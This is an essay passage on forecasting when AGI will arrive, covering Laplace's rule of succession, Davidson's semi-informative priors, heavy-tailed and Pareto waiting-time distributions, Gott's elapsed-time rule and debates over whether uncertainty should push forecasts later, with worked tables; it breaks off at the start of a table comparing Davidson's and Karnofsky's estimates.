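The starting date can matter much more, as acknowledged in the footnote. Someone could start counting in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on machine intelligence, or in 2008, when researchers held the first conference on AGI. The table shows what each choice would have meant in 2012.

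| First year counted | Failures by 2012 | AGI within 30 years, uniform prior | Median date, uniform prior | AGI within 30 years, four equally likely rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 62 | 32% | 2075 | 7% |
| 1956 | 56 | 34% | 2069 | 7% |
| 2008 | 4 | 86% | 2017 | 25% |

Starting the count with Turing or with Dartmouth makes little difference, but starting in 2008 discards nearly all the evidence and leaves in place the high probability that the uniform prior gives to early arrival. The later date can be defended, because much of the earlier AI research was not aimed at general intelligence or was done on computers that may have been far too weak for it. But someone who accepts that argument has only four failures to learn from, and should be especially careful about the prior.

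### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson developed the coin model much further for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had received only yearly updates on how many people were working on AI, how much computation they were using, and whether AGI had arrived.

After 64 failures up to 2020, the rule of succession would give this person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because at the start, in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With one-month trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

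Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the comments on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference were very optimistic and expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. He also calculated that yearly and daily trials both give about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 if it has not arrived by early 2028. Davidson agreed that the length of a trial eventually stops mattering, but only after the rule has already implied that AGI should almost certainly exist. He thought the Dartmouth optimism was some reason for a high starting probability, but not for one as high as 50%. Even the quick and dramatic technological advances on his list took more than 50 years on average.

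Davidson's own model lets the forecaster choose the starting date, what counts as a trial, and two further numbers. The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial produces AGI. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

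1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. If N is 100 instead, the estimate starts at 1/100, and the effect of a hundred failures depends on v. They lower the estimate to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the change was too small when v was 10 and far too large when v was 0.1. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

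He found the first-trial probability much harder to choose, and it matters more than anything else in the model. He estimated it by comparing AGI with several other kinds of achievement:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and had built, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggested about 1/300 a year, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century.
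- Developments that transform work and society have been rare. If there have been two so far, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130.
- Mathematicians resolve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year. Davidson had the best data here but thought the comparison the least relevant.

He also checked that the same reasoning, applied to other technologies under development, would not predict an implausible number of revolutions in the next decade. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. When he counted in calendar years from 1956, the central estimate gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, the low end gave 1.5%, and the high end gave 8.9%.

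Sempere suspected that this counted the same evidence twice. People know AGI is very ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so those years may already have lowered the first-trial probability before the model adjusts for them. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that hindsight might have influenced his range, in which case his probabilities were too low.

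### Counting research instead of years

A year in which a handful of people worked on AI should count less than a year in which tens of thousands did, so Davidson tried two other definitions of a trial. One was a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put into AI. The other was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He used percentage increases because he did not know, even to within several powers of ten, how much work or computation AGI would take.

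Both changes raised the forecast. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for all American research, so it was completing more trials each year than a typical field. Computation was growing even faster. Its price had fallen by a factor of about a hundred billion since 1956, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036 while companies spent much more on their largest systems.

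| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine these, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then lowered the weight of the versions under which 64 years of failure were unlikely. This gave a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other assumptions he found plausible. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the work, gives about 2044 as the date by which AGI is 10% likely and puts the median after 2100.

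If AGI might be impossible, starting with a lower probability of early success can lead to a higher forecast later. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that 64 failures would leave this person more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be below 2%. If the same person had begun with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/2, the chance by 2036 would be 6.3%, because the failures would be less surprising if AGI were possible and so weaker evidence that it is impossible.

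### How much the failures themselves contribute

We can measure the effect of the 64 failures by comparing the estimates with and without them. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI within 16 years is 5.1% at the start and 4.2% after 64 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 it falls from 14% to 8.9%, and with Laplace's 1/2 it falls from 94% to 20%. The failures therefore lower the estimate much more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who expected the work to take centuries.

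Davidson concluded that a long record of failure is not enough to justify a very low forecast. In his model, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% had to have believed before research began that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. This also holds for people who count failures from long before 1956. When Davidson weighted the earlier years by population or by the pace of growth, they counted for only about 140 to 220 modern years in total, and his central estimate fell from about 4% to about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would lower the chance to about 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time.

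### Where research differs from a coin

AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, so its chance of arriving was not constant from year to year, as it would be for a coin toss. Researchers may have to solve several problems first, perhaps in a particular order. Davidson tested models that split the task into separate parts, adjusting them so that they all gave the same chance of success within a century. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI, given that it has not yet arrived, starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. In his central case, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with a single part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

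The answers are this close only because the forecaster does not know how many parts remain. Suppose someone knew that three independent problems had each gone unsolved despite 64 years of effort. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Even a little knowledge about the state of the research can therefore matter more than the whole record of failure.

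If someone knows roughly the most work AGI could require, the hazard rate rises with each failure instead of falling. Davidson considered a person who thinks developing AGI needs at least 10²¹ calculations and probably no more than 10⁴¹. The upper figure is his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of evolving animals. If this person keeps 20% for even larger amounts and spreads the rest evenly, each tenfold increase in computation within the range starts with a 4% chance of being the one that produces AGI. That chance rises as earlier increases fail, and if all of them have failed, the last one has a chance of 4/24, or about 17%. Davidson's main model cannot represent this view, so he included it separately in his estimate for computation. It gave a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how much companies spent.

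### What has changed since 2021

Davidson's 2021 forecast of 8% deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He intended it as a starting point, and his first correction would be to lower the probability of AGI within a few years, because AI was still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 for this reason would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

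AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so the model still implies roughly 4.6% for someone in isolation. But the evidence Davidson left out has changed. The growth of METR's time horizons and the use of AI in AI research remove much of the reason for adjusting the forecast downwards, though they do not prove that AGI is close. They also make 4.6% a poor estimate for anyone who has followed the field, because the coin model counts a year of rapid progress towards AGI the same as a year of no progress.

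## Why did two authors propose a heavy-tailed distribution?

In 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a Pareto distribution, which the coin model's waiting times very nearly follow. Rayhawk and colleagues had already used "heavy-tailed" in the subtitle of their 2009 paper.

A heavy tail makes very long waits much more likely. If a wait has an exponential distribution with a median of 57 years, it has a 25% chance of lasting more than 114 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting more than 171. With a Pareto distribution of the kind the coin model produces and the same median, those chances are 33% and 25%.

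### Time to taxi

Fallenstein and Mennen chose to forecast when researchers will see how much work remains, and they called the time until then the "time to taxi". In Muehlhauser and Salamon's ditch analogy, taxiing begins when the diggers learn how long the ditch is.

Modeling the time to taxi, instead of the whole wait for AGI, makes an argument from ignorance easier to defend. A model of the whole wait might assume that nobody knows how much work remains. If researchers then learn that about fifteen years of engineering remain, the assumption becomes false and the model's probabilities become wrong. A model of the time to taxi only covers the period when the assumption is true. It is also more plausible that taxiing could begin in any year, since one discovery might show how much work is left. AGI itself could hardly arrive next year if researchers had yet to invent most of its parts.

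The disadvantage is that anyone who wants a date for AGI has to add the time spent taxiing. The coin model gave a 34% chance of success within 30 years of 2012. If that is the chance that taxiing starts by then, and AGI arrives fifteen years after taxiing starts, the chance of AGI within the same 30 years is 21%. AGI might also arrive without any taxiing, if researchers built it before they understood how close they were.

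It may be hard to tell when taxiing has begun. In 1965, Herbert Simon thought he could see how much work remained, but he was wrong. A clear idea of the remaining work therefore also has to be correct, and people may be able to confirm that only afterwards.

An AI-generated abstract of the paper gives three justifications for the Pareto distribution: dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's rule of succession with an unknown hazard rate.

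### Dimensional analysis

Dimensional analysis relies on the fact that a correct answer can't depend on the choice of units. Suppose s years have passed without taxiing, and a forecaster knows no other relevant length of time, such as how long similar projects usually take. The chance that the wait will reach twice its present length must then be the same whether s is five or five hundred, because the forecaster has nothing to compare s with.

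Let h(k) be the chance that the wait reaches k times its present length. To reach six times that length, it must first double and then triple, so h(6) = h(2) × h(3). In general, h(jk) = h(j) × h(k). The only decreasing functions with this property are powers, h(k) = k⁻ᵃ for some positive number a, which give a Pareto distribution.

The argument gives the shape of the distribution but not the exponent a. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studied things that we should expect to last longer the longer they have already lasted. The median further wait always equals the time already spent if a is 1, and three times that if a is 1/2. The table shows how much the exponent matters after a wait of 57 years.

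| Exponent a | Ends within 10 years | Ends within 30 years | Lasts beyond 200 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8% | 19% | 47% | 171 years |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 22% | 57 years |
| 2 | 28% | 57% | 5% | 24 years |

A forecaster who is truly ignorant has no reason to prefer one row over another. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) proposes representing ignorance with a set of distributions, similar to Pareto distributions with every possible exponent, and finds that such a set yields no prediction. For taxiing, the chance within 30 years could be anything from almost zero to almost 100%.

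This is a good objection to anyone who claims to get an exponent of 1 from ignorance alone, because choosing that exponent requires an additional judgement. But all three rows give a probability of at least 8% to the next ten years and at least 5% to waits of more than two centuries.

### Stable distributions

A long project often consists of a series of delays. If the delays are independent and similar, and their variance is finite, their total approaches a normal distribution (the bell curve) as the number of delays grows. If their variance is infinite, the total can approach a different stable distribution. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape, apart from scale or position. Every stable distribution except the normal has a tail that falls off as a power law, as a Pareto distribution does.

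This is the weakest of the three justifications, because the total delay is heavy-tailed only if the individual delays are. Someone who thinks the delay at each step of AI research has limited variability should expect the total to be approximately normally distributed.

Ord describes a way to get a heavy tail without assuming one, and attributes it to the essayist Nassim Taleb. If a quantity moves up and down at random, with no overall trend, the time it takes to reach a threshold has a stable distribution with an exponent of 1/2. For AI, this would mean that researchers' understanding was as likely to go backwards as forwards. If their understanding improves even slowly on average, the heavy tail disappears.

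Taleb's mechanism also produces a distribution that differs from a Pareto distribution at the start. With a median of 57 years, this distribution gives a 2% chance that the wait ends within five years, compared with 8% for the coin model.

### An unknown hazard rate

Suppose taxiing begins at a constant rate of λ per year. If a forecaster knows λ, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−λt). This is an exponential distribution, which doesn't have a heavy tail. The heavy tail appears when the forecaster doesn't know λ.

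A convenient prior for an unknown rate is the gamma distribution, which has the density

f(λ) = (bᵃ/Γ(a)) λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ)

Here Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The number a determines how much weight the prior gives to rates near zero, with smaller values giving more. The number b, in years, determines how strongly the prior disfavours high rates. To find the chance of waiting more than t years, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible rates:

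P(T > t) = (bᵃ/Γ(a)) ∫₀^∞ λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−(b+t)λ) dλ

For any positive c, the integral of λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−cλ) from zero to infinity is Γ(a)/cᵃ. Setting c equal to b + t gives

P(T > t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

For long waits this falls as a power of t, and the exponent is the a from the prior. (Strictly, it is b + t that has a Pareto distribution.)

Now suppose that s years pass without taxiing. The chance of this at a given rate is e^(−λs), so Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by that amount. The result is another gamma distribution, with b + s in place of b. The chance of waiting at least t more years is therefore ((b + s)/(b + s + t))ᵃ. If a is greater than 1, the expected further wait is

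(b + s)/(a − 1)

Each year of waiting adds 1/(a − 1) years to the expected further wait. If a is 2, for example, a year without taxiing makes it one year longer.

If a is 1 or less, the expected wait is infinite, but the median is still finite, at (b + s)(2^(1/a) − 1) years. When a is 1, each year of waiting therefore adds a year to the median. Ord does not think an infinite mean makes such a distribution unphysical, since the mean is only a summary and nobody has to wait forever. But the mean depends entirely on waits far longer than anyone has evidence about, so he prefers the median.

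With a = 1 and b = 1 in 1956, the result after 56 years of failure is 57/(57 + t), which matches the coin model's result for 2012.

As with the coin, the rate itself never changes. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive particle with an unknown half-life. The longer the particle lasts, the more likely it is to be one of the stable kinds.

The tail is heavy because the rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, and this doesn't require a gamma prior. Ord shows that a uniform prior between zero and any maximum rate also leads to a tail with an exponent of 1. If a forecaster adds 0.1% a year to every possible rate in the 57/(57 + t) model, so that none is below 0.1%, the chance of waiting more than 200 years falls only from 22% to 18%, but the chance of waiting more than 2,000 years falls from 2.8% to 0.4%.

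### Why a heavy tail can go with more attention to the near future

Fallenstein and Mennen based their conclusion about short-term strategies on a comparison with a less skewed distribution. Their example, quoted in MIRI's announcement, was the normal distribution. The table compares three distributions with a median of 57 years, including a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years.

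| Distribution | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Beyond 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57/(57 + t) | 15% | 34% | 64% | 22% |
| Exponential | 11% | 31% | 70% | 9% |
| Normal | 0.9% | 9% | 98% | Practically zero |

All three distributions place half their probability in the first 57 years. The normal distribution puts most of that half shortly before the median, while the other two have their highest density at the start. A planner using the normal distribution could almost ignore the next ten years, but one using 57/(57 + t) has to allow for a chance of about one in seven that AGI arrives in that time.

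Fallenstein and Mennen's practical conclusion depends on the assumption that taxiing could begin at any time, because that assumption, not the heavy tail, makes the early dates likely. The exponential distribution doesn't have a heavy tail, and it still gives an 11% probability for the first ten years. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, does have a heavy tail, but it gives only about 0.03% for the first ten years if its median is 57 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5.

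The comparison also depends on how wide the normal distribution is. Raising its standard deviation to 40 years gives a 12% chance that taxiing begins less than ten years from now, but 8 of those 12 percentage points are the chance that it began in the past. A normal distribution with this median can't represent very wide uncertainty without including past dates.

In the forum discussion *What’s a good probability distribution family*, one participant suggests the log-normal as a first guess for AGI but thinks it gives too little probability to both very early and very late dates. The discussion lists alternatives, including the log-logistic family, which has 57/(57 + t) as a special case.

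### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula without mentioning hazard rates. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that he was equally likely to have come at any point in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half. In that case, the wall would last for another third to three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, and Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993.

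More generally, under Gott's rule, something that has lasted s years has a chance of s/(s + t) of lasting at least t more. In 2013 AI research was 57 years old, counting from the Dartmouth conference. If taxiing had not begun, the rule gave a chance of 57/(57 + t) that it would not begin for another t years. The 50% interval ran from 19 to 171 more years, and the 95% interval from about 1.5 to about 2,200.

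Gott's rule has done well on groups of cases. Gott used the rule to make 95% intervals for how much longer 313 world leaders would stay in power after 27 May 1993. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) explains why we can learn little about any one case from such results. If someone picks a leader or a play at random without knowing its age, it is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. Once they learn its age, they need to know how long such things usually last to judge which half it is in. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, collected the ages of 24 dogs. For each of the six dogs over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott declined them, saying that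 the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list.

The gamma derivation is less open to this criticism because it starts from an explicit prior. But the two arguments are more alike than they seem. Gott's later, Bayesian version starts with a prior density proportional to 1/T for the total duration T, which makes every order of magnitude equally likely. He then multiplies by another 1/T, reasoning that something that lasts longer could have been observed at more moments. Caves rejects this step, arguing that learning something's current age only rules out shorter durations, so anyone who wants Gott's rule has to start with a prior proportional to 1/T².

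Sevilla and Erdil note that their imaginary success has the same effect as assuming an observer is equally likely to look at any moment. They also derive the formula from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives more weight to possibilities that a short computer program can describe. The simplified form gives a wait of k steps a weight of 1/k², the same as Caves's prior.

Gott's rule and Laplace's each add an assumption that has the same effect on the forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence that 57/(57 + t) is right.

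### Was there no known time scale in 2013?

Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best available guide when people can't identify any time scale, but that they usually can, especially for human activities. In 2013, AI forecasters had several time scales. Some expected computers to match the brain by a certain date, and Muehlhauser and Salamon expected whole brain emulation by about 2070. Forecasters could also have looked at how long other ambitious technologies took, as Davidson later did. But these methods measured different things, and the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined contradicted one another. It would have been more accurate to say there was no agreed time scale.

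This makes a large difference only for waits of many centuries. If a forecaster gives equal chances to average waits of 20, 60 and 180 years, with a constant hazard rate in each case, taxiing has a 20% chance of beginning within ten years and a 12% chance of taking more than 200 years to begin. The figures for the Pareto distribution, 57/(57 + t), were 15% and 22%. For waits of many centuries, the forecast with three time scales gives almost no probability, while the Pareto distribution still gives several per cent.

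The lack of a time scale also makes the forecast depend only on the time already spent, which is why the starting date can matter so much. A gamma prior with a b of 50 years would make it matter less, but choosing that b means choosing a time scale. With this prior and an exponent of 1, the median further wait in 2013 would have been 107 years counting from 1956 and 55 years counting from 2008, instead of 57 and five.

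### Can the rate stay constant while research grows?

The third justification assumes that the rate of finding a clear path to AGI stays constant from year to year, although the number of AI researchers was growing. If twice as many people look for a path, they should find it sooner.

One response is to make the rate constant per unit of work. Suppose total research grows by 11% a year, the rate Davidson gave for AI research, and the chance that taxiing has not begun is inversely proportional to the total work done. The chance of waiting more than t years is then 1/1.11ᵗ, which falls exponentially. The median wait is less than seven years, and the chance of waiting more than 57 is only 0.3%. Gott's rule gives the same answer if we treat the present as a random point in all the work researchers will do before taxiing begins, instead of a random point in time.

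A median of seven years would have been far too confident in 2013. It relies on the same imaginary success as before and assumes that the next unit of work will be at least as productive as earlier ones. Davidson's method of counting percentage increases avoids the second problem. If each doubling of the total is equally likely to be the one that shows how much work remains, and the total doubles at a steady pace, the rate per year stays constant and the distribution again has a heavy tail. If research growth speeds up or slows down, the rate rises or falls with it.

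Ord worked out how fast the hazard rate can grow without eliminating the heavy tail. If the rate grows as a power of time, and the forecaster has a uniform prior over its overall size, the tail still follows a power law, but with a larger exponent. For instance, if the rate grows in proportion to time, the exponent rises from 1 to 2. If it grows exponentially, the heavy tail disappears. A participant in *What’s a good probability distribution family* expected the rate to grow exponentially and gave AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. Another replied that this distribution was much too narrow because nobody knows the growth rate well enough.

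The reply has some mathematical support. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled AI systems that improve AI software, with each improvement helping to produce the next. In the simplest version, software quality A grows according to

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

If ε is positive, growth keeps accelerating and A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(εg), where g is today's growth rate. Li and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.39 for ε and a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, which give a time of about 17 months. With an ε of 0.039 it is about 14 years, and with 0.0039 about 139 years.

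If ε could be anywhere just above zero, the chance of waiting longer than t is the chance that ε is less than 1/(gt). For long waits, this chance falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the coin model. The expected wait is infinite, even though the growth is certain to run away eventually. Li and colleagues prove that this is also true when improvements come at random times. They model runaway growth, not taxiing, and warn that their figures are not forecasts. But their result means an accelerating process can have a heavy-tailed wait unless the forecaster can rule out values of ε close to zero.

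## Does not knowing the date make AGI less likely soon?

Fallenstein and Mennen's distribution assigns more probability to the next ten years than a bell curve with the same median does. Others have instead concluded that if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it probably won't arrive soon.

When the mathematical physicist John Baez asked Yudkowsky about timescales in a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said he had no logical way of knowing the answer and was reluctant to make one up. On LessWrong, one reader called this hypocritical because Yudkowsky had written against refusing to give probabilities. Another replied that Yudkowsky did have a distribution, and recalled him saying he spent about half his planning effort on an intelligence explosion before roughly 2040 and half on a later one.

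A commenter then agreed that spreading out one's probability is a good technical replacement for saying "I don't know", and concluded that the more spread out it is, the safer people should feel, because less of it lies in the near future. The comment was about the time until human extinction, but the same reasoning applies to the arrival of AGI.

This argument has some sound mathematics behind it. AGI can't arrive in the past, so a forecaster who stretches a distribution can only stretch it towards later dates. If every possible wait becomes twice as long, the chance of AGI within 30 years falls to what used to be the chance within 15. Spreading probability evenly over the next 1,000 years instead of the next 100 lowers the chance of AGI within 30 years from 30% to 3%.

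Someone in the discussion then remarked that "50% before 2040" did not sound very spread out. In 2011, that meant a 50% chance of AGI within 29 years, which is not very reassuring.

A low yearly probability can also add up. *What To Do*, a LessWrong thread about Baez's decision to work on environmental problems, includes a comment that a small chance every year can build into near certainty by some date. Someone replied, "If independent." Both were right. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, independently, it has a 64% chance of arriving within 50 years. But suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The chance for the first year is still 2%, but the chance within 50 years is 44%, and the chance can't rise above 50% over any length of time.

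It is also doubtful that a later AGI would be safer. In *Timescales Matter*, another thread about the interview, a commenter pointed out that computers keep getting faster while researchers look for the insights they need. An AGI that arrives later would therefore start out on more powerful hardware, which could make it more dangerous.

### Widening a late forecast and an early one

Stretching every wait makes a distribution wider, but it also moves the median later. A forecaster who becomes less sure of a date could instead keep the median and widen the range on both sides of it. Suppose the wait is log-normal with a median of m years, and its logarithm has standard deviation σ. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then

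P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Increasing σ brings the expression in brackets closer to zero, and Φ(0) is 50%. Widening therefore raises the chance of AGI by any date before the median and lowers the chance for any date after it.

The table shows this for two forecasters, with medians of 80 years and 10 years. In the first row, each forecaster's 80% interval runs from the median divided by 1.5 to the median times 1.5. The other rows use factors of 4 and 10.

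| Factor | 80% interval, median 80 years | AGI within 30 years | 80% interval, median 10 years | AGI within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53 to 120 years | 0.1% | 7 to 15 years | 99.97% |
| 4 | 20 to 320 years | 18% | 2.5 to 40 years | 85% |
| 10 | 8 to 800 years | 29% | 1 to 100 years | 73% |

The commenter's inference is right for the second forecaster but wrong for the first. Someone who had been sure that AGI was about 80 years away, and then accepted that such dates are very hard to predict, should become much more concerned about the next 30 years. This case mattered for readers who felt confident that AGI was a century off, which was one of the two kinds of confidence Muehlhauser warned against in his 2013 essay.

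### Ignorance on different scales

Someone who knows nothing about the date has no median estimate to keep. There is more than one way for this person to treat all dates alike, which might seem the right approach.

One way to spread the probability is to give every year the same share, as in the examples of 100 and 1,000 years. Another is to give every order of magnitude the same share, so that a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. The chance of AGI within 30 years is then log 30/log 1,000, or about 49%. It would be 3% if the probability were spread evenly over the years from 1 to 1,000.

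The chance also depends on the ends of the range. On the logarithmic scale, raising the shortest possible wait from one year to ten makes the chance of AGI within 30 years 24%, and lowering it to one month makes the chance 63%.

Whether one distribution is more spread out than another can depend on the scale. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ for outcomes with probabilities pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of three bits. But to calculate the entropy for the date of AGI, someone first has to decide what counts as an outcome.

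| How the forecaster spreads waits of 1 to 1,000 years | Entropy, counting single years | Entropy, counting tenfold ranges | AGI within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over years | 10.0 bits | 0.5 bits | 3% |
| Evenly over the logarithm | 7.8 bits | 1.6 bits | 49% |

Each distribution is more uncertain than the other by one of the measures, but neither plausibly describes what people knew in 2013. The first gives a 90% chance that AGI is more than a century away. The second gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives between one and two years from now, the same chance it gives to the whole period between 500 and 1,000 years from now. A forecaster needs to know something about AI research to choose between them, so the forecast no longer comes from ignorance.

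### Yudkowsky and Shulman

A draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* put Yudkowsky's median date for the intelligence explosion at about 2035 and Carl Shulman's at about 2080, a 45-year gap.

On LessWrong, a reader of the draft asked whether there was an explicit calculation behind 2035. Yudkowsky replied that he might take the years out and mention only the gap. He thought the distribution was important but called trying to time the intelligence explosion in many ways "a huge distraction". The reader objected that the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the separate organisation that taught rational thinking, so others should be able to examine the calculation. In the version he last revised in September 2013, Yudkowsky gives the gap without either year and says the discrepancy between the two men's "I don't knows" is too large to ignore.

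He was right that the gap matters. Neither man published a full distribution, but if each had an 80% interval running from a quarter of his median wait to four times it, Yudkowsky's would have run from about 2018 to 2101 and Shulman's from about 2030 to 2281. They would have agreed that nobody could name the decade, and their intervals would have overlapped for about 70 years. Yet Yudkowsky would have given a 61% chance of an intelligence explosion within 30 years, and Shulman 23%. Someone who trusted them equally and averaged their probabilities would have arrived at a 42% chance and a median of 2051.

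A comment in *Timescales Matter* suggests why well-informed people can disagree so widely. They may agree on the facts but weigh them differently, and there is too little data to show whose weights are right. The thread's author had tried The Uncertain Future, the website Salamon helped build, and did not find it very helpful because the answer depended on how hard AI is and how closely a computer must simulate a brain. The author had no good estimate of either.

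### Does humility require a later date?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) discusses the claim that people who doubt their own forecasts should move them later. The piece is a dialogue, mostly about a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train a human-level AI, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of AI transforming the world by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky thought these dates were too late and the method worthless. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available.

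Humbali, an invented character, then argues that Yudkowsky should move towards the report's dates simply because he might be wrong. Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier, so he puts more probability on each year before 2050, which gives his distribution lower entropy. Humbali says that the more Yudkowsky doubts this distribution, the further he should move towards one with higher entropy, and that this means a later median.

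Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone might reason that it will probably take about 50,000 more. The resulting distribution has very high entropy, but it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years. (With a median of 50,000 years, the formula from the coin model gives 98%.) Humbali admits that this person would be overconfident.

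Humbali falls back on the claim that a median of 30 years is the most uncertain position anyone could hold. A later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will, and both seem too confident to Humbali. But the same argument would support a median of 10 years or 100, since every median puts half the probability before some date and half after it. Yudkowsky considers the 30-year median one more guess, and he sees no reason why everyone who is uncertain should adopt it.

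It helps to write down what doubt does to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's model gives probability p₁ to AGI within 30 years, and the forecaster has confidence w in the model. If the forecaster would otherwise believe p₂, the overall probability is

p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂

When a model gives a probability of 60% (p₁) and the forecaster is 80% confident in the model (w), the overall forecast is 52% if the probability without the model (p₂) is 20%, but 66% if it is 90%. Allowing for error in the model moves the forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without it, and the forecaster has to justify that belief separately. Yudkowsky is right that Humbali never gives that justification.

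When a forecast is close to 0% or 100%, doubt tends to move it away from that extreme, because there is much more room for error on one side. If p₁ is 1%, even a p₂ of 20% raises the result to nearly 5%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Doom and David Hume* makes a similar point about the danger from AI, arguing that most people should widen their error bars and that this counts against those who put the risk below 0.5%.

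A forecaster can also learn from past mistakes which way to adjust. Yudkowsky says he moves his dates a little later because events have tended to happen more slowly than he guessed. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability. He accepts that some readers will find this forecast relevant, but he doesn't want to seem to argue that because he once got it wrong, nobody else can do better. The forecast is one piece of evidence that his guesses run early, but it doesn't show that the right date is 2050.

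His own forecast is hard to assess, because he declines to name a median and says only that his behaviour seems to imply one well before 2050. He also says that Open Philanthropy did not argue as Humbali does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most discussion is now about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If that is right, anyone who expected AGI sooner than the report did would have made their forecast worse by moving towards its dates in 2021.

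### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Some people think an early date is unlikely because the claim seems too wild to accept without very good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what could justify this reaction. He was forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology.

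He suggests that when a claim seems too wild, some simple way of looking at it usually makes it very unlikely. If someone says their startup will be the next Google, we can point to the huge number of startups that were not. This gives a prior, which tells us how much further evidence the founder needs. If one startup in a million succeeds on that scale, the evidence must multiply the odds by about a million before success is as likely as not.

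For AI, Karnofsky compared his own probabilities with Davidson's, which use no information about AI except how long people have tried to build it and how much effort they have made. The last column of the table shows the factor by which other evidence would have to multiply Davidson's odds to reach Karnofsky's.

| Arrival by | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Required change in the odds |
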